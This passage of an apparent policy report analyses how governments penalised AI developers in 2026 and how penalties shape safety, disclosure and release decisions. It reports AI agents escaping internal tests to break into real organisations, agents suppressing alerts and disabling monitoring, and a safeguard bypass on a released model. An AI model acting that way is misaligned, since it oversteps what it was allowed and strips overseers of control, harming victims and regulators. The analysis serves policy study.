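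There are no reports that Australia cancelled or suspended a government contract with OpenAI. Its main commercial dispute with the developers is about copyright and began before the breach became known. The government had refused to exempt OpenAI's and Anthropic's model training from copyright law and wanted the companies to negotiate licences with Australian rights holders, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

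Albanese called the breach minor from a privacy point of view, which partly explains the mild response. The government also wants the industry's cooperation. Marles said Australia could not run away from the technology and had to engage with frontier companies to influence it.

Critics thought the government had been too cautious. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, called the package a capitulation to the technology industry because the government had agreed only to consider the toughest steps, not to take them. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that fines cannot deter companies this rich and that their leaders should face criminal liability. He may be right about fines, but personal liability would give managers a strong reason not to write down what a test had revealed. The effect would depend largely on how well the law protected people who reported problems.

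### California's lawsuit

California took the strongest legal action over the break-ins. On November 16, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

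The suit makes two claims. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, concerns misleading statements and unauthorized access to other people's systems. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance (a harm to a whole community) and that its dangers outweigh its social value.

The nuisance claim could discourage developers from running risky tests if a court treated the tests themselves as a nuisance. Developers run such tests partly to find out what a model can do before the public gets it. Bonta's complaint is about testing without adequate containment, so a careful ruling could require better isolation without restricting the tests.

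OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also says OpenAI obstructed his investigation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, and of refusing to describe every incident it knew about.

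But Bonta also used OpenAI's disclosures against it. He cites the company's report that its internal agents could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If OpenAI had published neither, he would have had less evidence. But his claim of deception would be stronger if OpenAI had hidden these findings and he had uncovered them.

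OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. His objection has some merit, since Anthropic also disclosed breaches of real organizations and is not named in Bonta's suit. Bonta could reply that OpenAI had far more incidents, and that he sued partly because the company would not give him a full account of them.

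Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by misleading statement. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The court orders he seeks may matter more than the money, because they could set conditions on how OpenAI trains and tests models internally. The court has not yet ruled on any of these requests.

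### Federal and European measures

The US federal government treated OpenAI more leniently over its agents' break-ins than it had treated Anthropic over Fable 5. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June after researchers reported a bypass with no known victims. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, but OpenAI kept its products on the market and released a stronger model in September.

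One plausible reason for the difference is that an export order keeps a model from foreign users, and users had not caused the break-ins. Sacks also said the administration acted against Anthropic because Amodei refused to cooperate, while OpenAI had given officials a say in the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. If he is right, a developer's relations with officials may count for more than the harm its models do.

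The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. The FTC may have added questions about the break-ins since then. It had announced no penalty by early October.

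On September 29 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

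An outside auditor with access to a company's test records might find internal break-ins that the company had missed or kept quiet. Brundage and colleagues had wanted governments to require such audits before buying from a developer, which would give the developer more reason to cooperate than a voluntary promise does. Federal policy was also uncoordinated. Four days before Anthropic signed the accord, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's finding that the company was a supply-chain risk.

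The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Since August 2, the AI Act has allowed it to fine providers of general-purpose models and restrict their products. It can begin by requesting information, and it can fine a provider that refuses to answer or gives a misleading reply. These requests need not be public, so the Commission may have questioned developers about the break-ins without announcing it.

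The AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, a duty that Australia is still considering. But the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or lasting disruption to critical infrastructure, so the Medicare breach might not qualify. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could struggle to apply it to an experimental agent that escaped from an internal test, unless the developer was already selling the same model in Europe.

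### What developers did without an order

OpenAI restricted its own work over the break-ins more than any government did. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

In late September the company, which had already stopped some work, said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in a training run had got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Neither explanation involves a government order, though officials were among the victims in the second.

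OpenAI also held back part of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began to release on September 3. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company called it its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full functions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

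Anthropic and Meta also slowed down. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted cyber tests run by outside parties and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

None of these companies publicly gave fear of government action as a reason. OpenAI said it based its decisions on what its models had done in tests. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also makes commercial sense, because business customers are unlikely to want an agent that goes beyond its instructions, and they might sue if it attacked someone while working for them.

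Fear could still have played a part, since a company has little reason to admit to it. The limits on Astra are the most likely example. Officials had made clear in June that they expected to be consulted on any model as capable as Mythos, so OpenAI might have held back Astra's cyber functions partly to avoid a dispute. But OpenAI's own policy also supported the limits, so it is unclear from the decision which reason mattered more.

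Legal penalties seem unlikely to have been the main cause of the August pause, because OpenAI started it before Australia knew about the Medicare breach and well before California's subpoena. But the Fable 5 order was already two months old, and developers knew how quickly the Commerce Department could act.

### Whether early disclosure helped

OpenAI's late report to Australia damaged its standing there. Albanese told Altman that the company had taken too long, and the government called the disclosure "inadequate" in its announcement. But no one has reported that the delay led to a fine, a block or a lost contract.

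The Hugging Face case suggests that quick disclosure doesn't protect a developer from punishment. OpenAI announced its agents' role the day after identifying it, then published detailed reports, and California still sued. The harm was also greater, because hundreds of agents had attacked a company for days. A later announcement might well have made the lawsuit worse.

The New South Wales breach is a closer comparison to the Medicare case because OpenAI reported both to Australian authorities within a month. OpenAI reported the New South Wales breach within 48 hours and has apparently faced no penalty for it. It faced no penalty for its late report in the Medicare case either, so the only visible benefit of reporting quickly was less criticism.

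Anthropic disclosed its three breaches in July and a fourth in September, and no government has publicly sued or fined it over them. It is hard to judge how prompt the disclosures were, because the dates when the company first learned of the breaches have not been widely reported. Dave Orr, who is responsible for safeguards at Anthropic, told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of records after the Hugging Face attack and found nothing like the break-ins at Australian government sites. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but the search may simply have left it with fewer incidents to explain than OpenAI.

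Australia may be the first country in this group to reward early reporting by law. Its review suggests protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how the government may use what companies tell it about cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon said a law would make clear what governments expect. It would also make it illegal for competitors to stay silent about break-ins, which companies can currently choose whether to report.

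## What penalties cost and how they change release decisions

A developer deciding whether to keep a safeguard, delay a model or report a flaw has to guess how officials will react and how much that will cost. Most of the public evidence on cost comes from Anthropic, which described its losses in court in March and its business risks to investors in October. Anthropic had a reason to make the damage look large in court, because it needed to show that it could not wait for relief.

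### The losses Anthropic claimed in court

Anthropic's executives estimated the designation's financial effect on March 9, ten days after Hegseth announced it. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026). The estimate covered the whole business and allowed for the chance that any given customer might read the ban broadly. The hundreds of millions of dollars at risk from work for the Pentagon itself were a small part of the total. Rao also expected Anthropic to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon.

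Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector sales, expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from current and anticipated Pentagon contracts. Anthropic had hoped for more than $500 million in annual public-sector revenue in 2026, and he said most of that could disappear if contractors cut ties.

Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, said one partner replaced Claude with a rival model in a Food and Drug Administration project, which ended hopes of more than $100 million in future sales. He said the Pentagon dispute also disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million, and one customer paused a $15 million contract. A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, citing the dispute.

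Smith's examples add up to about $300 million, well short of billions, and most of that was business Anthropic hoped to win. But they cover only ten days, and they would not include a customer that chose a competitor without telling Anthropic. More than 100 business customers had also written to Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the March 26 injunction had limited the measures' immediate effects. It described the loss of billions as something Anthropic feared would happen if the measures stood. However, the FASCSA designation stayed in force throughout, so some of the predicted loss of defence work probably occurred. Anthropic has not published a later count of its losses.

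### The prospectus

Anthropic had to describe the same disputes to investors before it sold shares to the public. It published its prospectus on October 26, and Reuters had seen a version by the start of that month. Government contracts brought in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to the Reuters report carried by Mint.

The ban may have lowered that figure, which makes the government look like a customer Anthropic could easily do without. If the figure covers 2026, it counts sales in a year when many agencies had stopped using Claude. It also leaves out private companies that buy Claude for defence work, and those companies account for much of the loss Rao predicted.

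Anthropic told investors that it might suffer "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from Trump's ban and the designation, and that the government could restrict its models again as it had in June. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, regardless of how the lawsuits end. SpaceX had also warned investors about its relations with the US government, but mainly about losing government business, while Anthropic expected the damage to spread to commercial customers.

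The prospectus also links this risk to Anthropic's views on safety, which the company said could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, says this might take the form of investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect staff.

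These warnings are weak evidence of how likely such measures are. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic's risk section runs to about 94 pages. But several items on the list had already happened, and the others would need no new law. An official could delay a visa or open an inquiry without saying that the company's opinions were the reason.

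### Why fast growth does not show that the penalty was cheap

Anthropic's run rate, a year's revenue projected from current sales, rose during the disputes from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion in late May, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. A funding round in May valued the company at about $965 billion.

Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts Anthropic's actual revenue at $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year and $16.96 billion for the third quarter, up 47% on the second. That works out to about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled in the quarter when the Commerce Department took two of the company's models offline.

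The penalties could have cost Anthropic a lot of money without this being obvious from its sales. Their cost is the difference between what the company sold and what it would have sold without them, and nobody observed the second number. If revenue would have been 5% higher over the nine months, Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion, close to the bottom of Rao's range. At the third quarter's pace, revenue grew by 5% roughly every 12 days, so a loss of that size would look like a delay of less than two weeks on a chart of sales.

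Comparing Anthropic's sales with OpenAI's would overstate Anthropic's loss, because some customers who left Anthropic presumably went to OpenAI. The comparison would count those sales twice, once as Anthropic's loss and once as growth that Anthropic should have matched.

A better argument that the cost was small is that Anthropic was short of computing power. Demand was so high in the spring that it was renting more from several companies. If it was turning business away, it could have given a lost customer's capacity to someone else. This would reduce the loss while the shortage lasted, but it would not bring back a defence contractor that had built its systems around a rival's model.

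The share sale raises the same difficulty. Anthropic had submitted a draft prospectus on June 1, eleven days before the export order. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, thought fighting the government hurt the company's future valuation. Yet in November, demand was strong enough for Anthropic to sell its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. It also sold more shares than planned and raised a record $81.3 billion.

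Prospective buyers lowered their valuations of Anthropic twice in the weeks before its IPO. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports valuations of up to $2 trillion in early October, $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and $1.2 to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on November 5. The article does not connect either cut with the government. Buyers may have considered the disputes minor, or already allowed for them in their first estimates.

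### When a safeguard is worth keeping

A penalty can lead a developer to drop a safeguard it would otherwise keep. In a simple model, the developer keeps the safeguard when B is greater than p × L, where B is what the safeguard is worth to the developer, p is the added chance of a penalty if it keeps the safeguard, and L is the loss if the penalty comes.

B includes accidents avoided, customers who want a safer product, and staff who would leave if the company dropped the safeguard. It also includes avoiding penalties for weak safeguards, such as the June export order. If a company is willing to give up income for a principle, that counts toward B too, even though it wouldn't appear in the company's accounts.

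The table estimates L for a developer with Anthropic's May run rate of $47 billion. The shares of revenue from the withdrawn models and from the contractors are assumptions, since Anthropic has not published either.

| Penalty | Assumption | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all government contracts | They bring in 1% of revenue, the most the prospectus allows | 1% × $47 billion | At most $0.47 billion a year |
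| An 18-day withdrawal of leading models | The models earn 20% of revenue, and customers buy nothing else instead | 20% × $47 billion × 18/365 | About $0.46 billion, once |
| Loss of business with contractors | The lost business is 2.5% of revenue | 2.5% × $47 billion | About $1.2 billion a year |

The withdrawal estimate is too high for what happened in June, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to an older Claude model. The estimate better fits the withdrawal of a model that customers have used for months. The other two estimates could be too low if the penalty lasts, because Anthropic was growing fast and 1% of next year's revenue may be much more than 1% of this year's.

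Lost revenue also exceeds lost profit. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing in the first half of the year and about $5 billion in the third quarter. It can recover part of the loss if it can shift idle computers to other customers, but not if it has committed to paying for them and has nobody to sell to.

A use limit like Anthropic's puts the first and third items at risk, which total about $1.6 billion a year. If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance of losing both, the expected cost is about $330 million a year, and it should keep the limit only if the limit is worth more than that. Contractors account for most of this cost. Under an ordinary cancellation, the developer could lose at most its government contracts, and a 20% chance of that would cost at most $94 million. On these assumptions, Hegseth's decision to designate Anthropic as well as cancel its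 contracts more than tripled the expected cost of refusing.

Anthropic's choice gives a rough idea of how much it valued its limits. If Amodei thought there was a 50% chance that Hegseth would carry out his threat of a designation, and that this would cost Anthropic $2 billion, he accepted an expected loss of $1 billion to keep two contract terms. But he may have expected a much smaller loss or thought that Hegseth was bluffing.

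### Smaller developers and developers that depend on the government

The same threat can reverse one developer's decision but not another's. The next table compares three developers that each estimate a 20% chance of losing all their government and contractor business. The two smaller companies are invented.

| Developer | Revenue a year | From government | From contractors | Loss if penalized | Expected loss at 20% |
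|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, mostly commercial | $47 billion | 1% | 2.5% | $1.6 billion | $330 million, or 0.7% of revenue |
| Small, mostly commercial | $1 billion | 1% | 2.5% | $35 million | $7 million, or 0.7% of revenue |
| Small, mostly defence | $1 billion | 40% | 20% | $600 million | $120 million, or 12% of revenue |

If a use limit is worth 1% of revenue to each company, both commercial developers should keep it until the chance of a penalty passes about 29%. The defence supplier should give it up once that chance passes 2%.

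The average loss still understates the risk to the defence supplier. A company that loses 60% of its revenue may not survive, so its managers will probably give a small chance of that loss more weight than the average suggests. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May and could afford to fight the government in two courts for months. A company with $1 billion in sales might have to accept the government's terms before a judge ruled, even if it was likely to win.

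The threat of a penalty will most affect the developers that sell the most to the military, which are also the ones whose limits on military use matter most. A consumer chatbot company can promise never to build weapons without losing anything.

### When it pays to report a flaw

Disclosure needs a slightly different calculation, because a developer that hides a flaw can still be caught. Let R be the expected penalty after it reports the flaw, d the chance that someone discovers a hidden flaw, and C the expected penalty after such a discovery. If the developer cares only about penalties, it reports the flaw when R is less than d × C.

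If there is a 10% chance that officials order the $0.46 billion withdrawal in the table after a report, R is about $46 million. If a concealed flaw, once discovered, has a 50% chance of leading to a withdrawal twice as long, C is about $460 million. Under these assumptions, the developer has a financial reason to report if the chance of discovery is above 10%, and to stay silent if it is lower.

Some kinds of flaw are much more likely to be discovered than others. Thousands of outsiders try to get around the safeguards of a public model, and Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass within days of the model's release. A developer that knows of such a weakness has good reason to report it first. The chance of discovery can be very small for incidents inside a company's own tests. Nobody in Australia, for example, had noticed the break-in at the Medicare portal before OpenAI reported it.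 Developers therefore have the most reason to stay silent about these incidents, even though governments rely heavily on developers to report them.

A developer that routinely hides flaws is also more likely to be caught than one that hides a single flaw. If each of 20 concealed incidents has an independent 5% chance of coming out, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. An investigator who finds one will ask about the others, as California's attorney general did with OpenAI. A large developer with many incidents should therefore be more willing to report than the figures for a single incident imply.

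Officials can make reporting more attractive by lowering R or raising d or C. Harsher penalties for concealment raise C, but they do little when discovery is unlikely. At a 1% chance of discovery, C would have to be 100 times R. Legal protection for developers that report in good faith lowers R directly, and outside inspection raises d. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting safety researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They warn that such protections must not leave a gap in liability, because a company should not be able to escape responsibility for a harm just by reporting it.

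A stock market listing may also change a developer's incentives to disclose problems. Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about a serious problem, so since its listing on November 19 Anthropic has had a new reason not to conceal one. But bad news can lower the share price the same day, so the company may also have a new reason not to admit minor problems.

### Release timing and staged access

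A developer can reduce the risk of a withdrawal by releasing its model later, after more testing or a government review. For a developer with $47 billion in annual revenue and a model that earns 20% of it, each day of delay costs about $26 million. If the voluntary review in the June executive order held up all sales of the model for the full 30 days, the delay would cost about $770 million, more than the 18-day withdrawal that the review might prevent.

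A developer may still have reason to volunteer for a review, although on those numbers alone none would. The review need not delay sales if it takes place while the developer is still running its own tests. Even if it does delay the launch, a new model starts with few customers, so the delay costs less than a later shutdown. Anthropic also did not know on June 12 that its models would be back in 18 days, and a developer that fears a six-month shutdown would pay a lot more to avoid it.

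Competition, by contrast, encourages developers to release sooner, because a cautious developer loses sales to rivals that do not wait. In February, Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem" when it dropped its pledge to pause. A government order can remove this problem if it binds every developer, but the June order bound only Anthropic. Linthicum thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model after seeing what happened, and described a "chilling effect" on research. OpenAI held a short preview of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, then released it.

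Staged access limits the sales a developer can lose while officials decide whether to act. Suppose a preview brings in a tenth of a model's normal sales. An 18-day withdrawal during the preview would cost $46 million instead of $460 million. But the developer forgoes about $23 million in sales to customers outside the preview each day it runs. If the chance of a withdrawal is 20%, and a preview removes that risk for the public release, the preview pays for itself only if it lasts less than four days.

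OpenAI's preview of Sol lasted 13 days, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted for much longer. Developers who run long previews must expect something worse than an 18-day withdrawal or have other reasons, such as fear of misuse or a shortage of computing power.

### Where to put a limit

A developer can drop a contractual limit for one customer without changing what anyone else gets, but removing a refusal trained into a model affects everyone who uses that model. Weakening the public model to please the Pentagon would make little sense for a company with Anthropic's sales. If the change drove away even 1% of its other business, the company would lose about as much as all its government contracts bring in.

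A separate government version like Claude Gov avoids that loss, but it costs money to train, test and maintain, and a small developer may be able to afford only one model. If that developer sells mainly to the military, its commercial customers may also get a model built to the military's preferences.

The value of a contract limit depends on whether the customer obeys it, because a developer in Anthropic's position can neither enforce the limit nor see a breach. An official who takes contracts seriously would still follow it. But a developer that doubted the customer would obey would be risking a penalty for little gain in safety, and would do better to insist on monitoring, as OpenAI did, or to stay out of the work.

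### Public argument

A developer's public statements can affect all its dealings with the government. Refusing a contract term gives officials a reason to end that contract, while a chief executive's criticism of the administration may also make officials less patient in the company's next export review, antitrust inquiry or visa case. In the calculation, speech raises p for every later decision, so its total effect is hard to estimate.

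According to Newsbeast, Anthropic acknowledged to investors that its positions and its executives' remarks had already drawn criticism from influential politicians, regulators and people in the industry. The company did not name Trump in that statement.

Amodei kept speaking publicly despite the pressure. In September, while waiting for the D.C. Circuit to rule, he published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and a few weeks later he had dinner with Trump. Anthropic may be unusual because its reputation for caution helps it attract customers and staff. A developer whose customers care only about price would gain less from speaking and could fall silent without anyone noticing, since a count of public statements leaves out the essays executives decided not to write.

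### Staff and investors

A developer has more reason to keep a safeguard when employees threaten to leave without it. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 because of pressure from its staff, though the government had made no threats. The possibility of visa trouble gives a developer a reason to drop a safeguard, because one with many foreign researchers could lose some of them over a dispute they had no part in. The June order briefly barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from two of its models.

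A share sale can make employees both more and less independent. Staff who can sell their shares can afford to resign on principle, but those who keep them lose money whenever a dispute with the government lowers the price. Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, so taking a stand that costs the company money now costs them money too.

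A penalty may cost a developer the most through its effect on investors. According to IT-Online's *Anthropic valued at $2trn in record IPO* (2026), Anthropic itself sold about 956 million shares in the offering. If fear of the government had lowered the price by just 1%, or 83 cents, the company would have raised about $790 million less, which is more than a full year of government contracts. Rao had warned the court in March that the designation would make it more expensive to raise money. A loss of that size would explain why a company might worry about this more than about the contracts.

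Anthropic sold above its first price range, so there is no sign that it accepted such a discount, but the disputes may have lowered the range itself. An investor can also have interests of its own. Amazon had put about $8 billion into Anthropic and promised up to $25 billion more, and Amazon's researchers found the bypass that led to the June order. Analysts quoted by Roytburg noted that Amazon also sells competing models. Others thought it had been alarmed by what it found.

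### What a market rewards without a government

So far B has been a number the developer knows. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out where part of it comes from. In his model, one developer sells access to an AI system to several companies, which build it into competing products. One of his examples is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings.

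The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then bargains with the developer over the price of access and decides how much further safety training to do with its own data. Finally, the agencies decide how much to sell. At each step, each company tries to maximize its profit, given what has already happened.

An agency's cost per unit sold is a + b/N^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b (distinct from B above) measures how expensive accidents are. N is the amount of useful safety data the model is trained on, and β measures how quickly extra data reduces accidents. The developer's data counts for less than an agency's own because it is less specific to travel, but it helps every agency.

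Tsoy finds that when the developer spends more on safety, the agencies spend less, but total safety does not fall. Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because each hopes to take business from the others. The developer may spend too little, because its safety work saves its customers money and it gets back only the share of those savings that it can bargain for. It spends more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed, because charging for each use makes customers use the model less.

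Suppose a safeguard saves customers $500 million a year and the developer can recover 40% of that, or $200 million, through higher prices. Faced with the $330 million expected penalty worked out above, the developer would drop the safeguard, even though it was worth keeping for everyone combined. Because the market already pays developers too little for safety, even a modest penalty can change their decision.

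Regulation works fairly well in Tsoy's model. A minimum safety standard raises spending on safety or leaves it unchanged, and fines raise it by making accidents more expensive. Subsidies also help, but the public pays for them. A standard that is too strict can make the product unprofitable, so customers stop using it or the developer leaves the market.

His results cover ordinary errors and exclude catastrophic risks, so they are better evidence about toxic or inaccurate answers than about weapons or cyberattacks. He assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly, that the competing companies are alike, and that AI does not let one of them drive out the rest. In the main version of his model, the developer pays nothing directly for accidents, but an extension that makes it liable gives similar results. He also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful. The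 Pentagon complained that Anthropic's limits made Claude less useful, so we cannot use his model to judge who was right in that dispute.

### Buying rules that reward safety

A government can also raise B by buying from developers that can show good safety practice. Identifying those developers is difficult, and the easiest method is to ask them. Several hundred US state and local bodies use the AI FactSheet, a form produced by the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies. It has 23 open-ended questions about how a system works, what data it uses and how the vendor has tested it.

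*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 FactSheets completed by vendors and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. The agencies wanted the forms to help them judge risks. Vendors often treated them as marketing or a harmless formality, and their answers frequently lacked the detail about design and testing that a buyer would need. The coalition mainly checked the forms for completeness, not accuracy.

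Vendors gave understandable reasons for saying little: a detailed answer might help a competitor, create legal trouble or confuse a reader, and brought no clear reward. This is a milder version of the earlier disclosure calculation, since the vendor bears the risks of candour and seldom loses a sale by being evasive. Kuehnert and colleagues still found the forms useful for starting conversations between buyers and vendors, and recommend following them with questions, tests or outside evaluation.

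None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees, so the findings may not fully apply to companies like OpenAI and Google. Those companies have the staff to write better answers, and journalists and researchers examine their claims. But they also have more to lose in court. California used OpenAI's published research against it, and a lawyer who followed that case would be unlikely to advise a developer to write more on a voluntary form.

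Outside audits would deal with part of this problem, because a buyer would not have to rely on the vendor's own description. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors would get more confidential information and look at the whole company. At the highest level an auditor could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire once their key assumptions no longer hold, and a non-profit body to supervise the auditors under government-approved standards.

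The reward would be modest for a large developer. If Anthropic earned a 30% profit on government sales of $0.47 billion, about $140 million a year would depend on meeting an audit requirement. That is probably enough to pay for an audit, but not enough to make the company hold back a leading model for more than a few days. For the defence supplier in the earlier table, 40% of revenue would depend on the same rule. Procurement rules would influence large commercial developers much more if banks, hospitals and insurers began to ask for the same audits.

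Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments require AI suppliers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer could then lose money by misjudging a developer's safeguards. But according to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. A rule requiring full coverage could exclude every frontier developer, so a workable rule would have to cap the required coverage and leave someone other than the insurer to bear the largest losses.

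Audit rules would also not have protected Anthropic from the Pentagon. An auditor can confirm that a developer's claims are true, but the Pentagon had already vetted the company and cleared it for Top Secret work. Its officials objected to what the contract forbade.

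## How disputes between states and developers escalate

The Pentagon and Anthropic mainly disagreed about who should decide how the military uses a model, rather than about facts that an audit could settle. In such a dispute, each side tries to make refusing worse for the other than giving in.

### The moves on each side

The table ranks the moves roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Side | Move | Used in 2026? |
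|---|---|---|
| State | Cancel contracts | Yes; the GSA dropped Anthropic's government-wide contract |
| State | Ban the product across government | Yes, by Trump's order of February 27 |
| State | Designate the supplier a risk | Yes, under two statutes |
| State | Block a release | Yes, in the June export order |
| State | Compel supply | Threatened in February but never carried out |
| State | Take control of the company | No known case |
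| Developer | Refuse the terms | Yes |
| Developer | Publicise the dispute | Yes |
| Developer | Sue | Yes, in two courts |
| Developer | Withdraw service | No; Anthropic offered to keep Claude running during a handover |
| Developer | Fund political campaigns | Yes, though not openly over the Pentagon dispute |
| Developer | Relocate | No known case |

Officials threatened at the same meeting to designate Anthropic and to compel supply, instead of working up this list one step at a time. They did not wait to see whether losing the contract would change the company's mind. Anthropic moved more slowly and sued only after the formal designation.

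Backing down was easier in the June dispute because Anthropic could add a classifier that officials could cite as a fix. The FASCSA designation was still in force nine months after Hegseth signed it, and Anthropic could not resolve that dispute without giving up the limits it was defending.

A state could take control of a developer by running it or by owning enough of it to direct its decisions. The nearest existing practice is the Pentagon's purchase of ownership stakes in private companies. Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate defence panel wants to limit these investments and create a board to oversee them. If the government owned a stake in a developer, an official could privately press it to change a policy, without a designation that a court might review.

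Political donations are harder to connect to a particular dispute. In February Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In his leaked memo, Amodei complained that Anthropic had not donated to Trump while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had. TAG24's *Anthropic CEO vows to fight Pentagon's unprecedented supply chain risk designation* puts Brockman's donations at $25 million. Amodei apologized for the memo and called it out of date. No public evidence shows that the donations affected either company's contracts.

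### A game with two stable outcomes

A simple game shows why both sides might choose a fight that leaves them worse off. The state either insists on an all-lawful-uses clause or accepts use limits, and the developer either holds to its limits or concedes. If the state accepts some limits and the developer concedes others, they reach a compromise. Each cell gives the state's payoff first and the developer's second, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

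| | Developer holds | Developer concedes |
|---|---|---|
| State insists | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| State accepts | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

An outcome is stable if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. If the state insists and the developer concedes, the state would fall from 4 to 3 by accepting limits, and the developer would fall from 2 to 1 by holding, so neither has a reason to change. The outcome in which the state accepts and the developer holds is also stable, because the state would fall from 2 to 1 by insisting, and the developer from 4 to 3 by conceding.

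The compromise is not stable, because the state can get 4 by insisting if the developer concedes, and the developer can get 4 by holding if the state accepts. Game theorists call this kind of game "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

A public ultimatum can win a dispute for the state, much as a driver can win at chicken by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. If the developer believes the state can no longer back down, it gets 1 by refusing and 2 by conceding, so it concedes. Hegseth's January memo committed him to the clause for every AI contract, and his February deadline made a retreat more embarrassing. But a developer can commit itself too. After Amodei publicly refused on February 26, conceding the next day would have damaged Anthropic's reputation with its staff and customers. When both sides commit, neither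 concedes and each gets 1.

The state and the developer can also clash without an ultimatum, because neither knows what the other will do. If the payoffs are treated as amounts and the developer holds half the time, the state averages 2.5 whether it insists (half of 1 plus half of 4) or accepts (half of 2 plus half of 3). The same is true for the developer if the state insists half the time. If both choose at random this way, they clash a quarter of the time, and each averages 2.5, less than the 3 it would get from a compromise.

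### When a rival will supply

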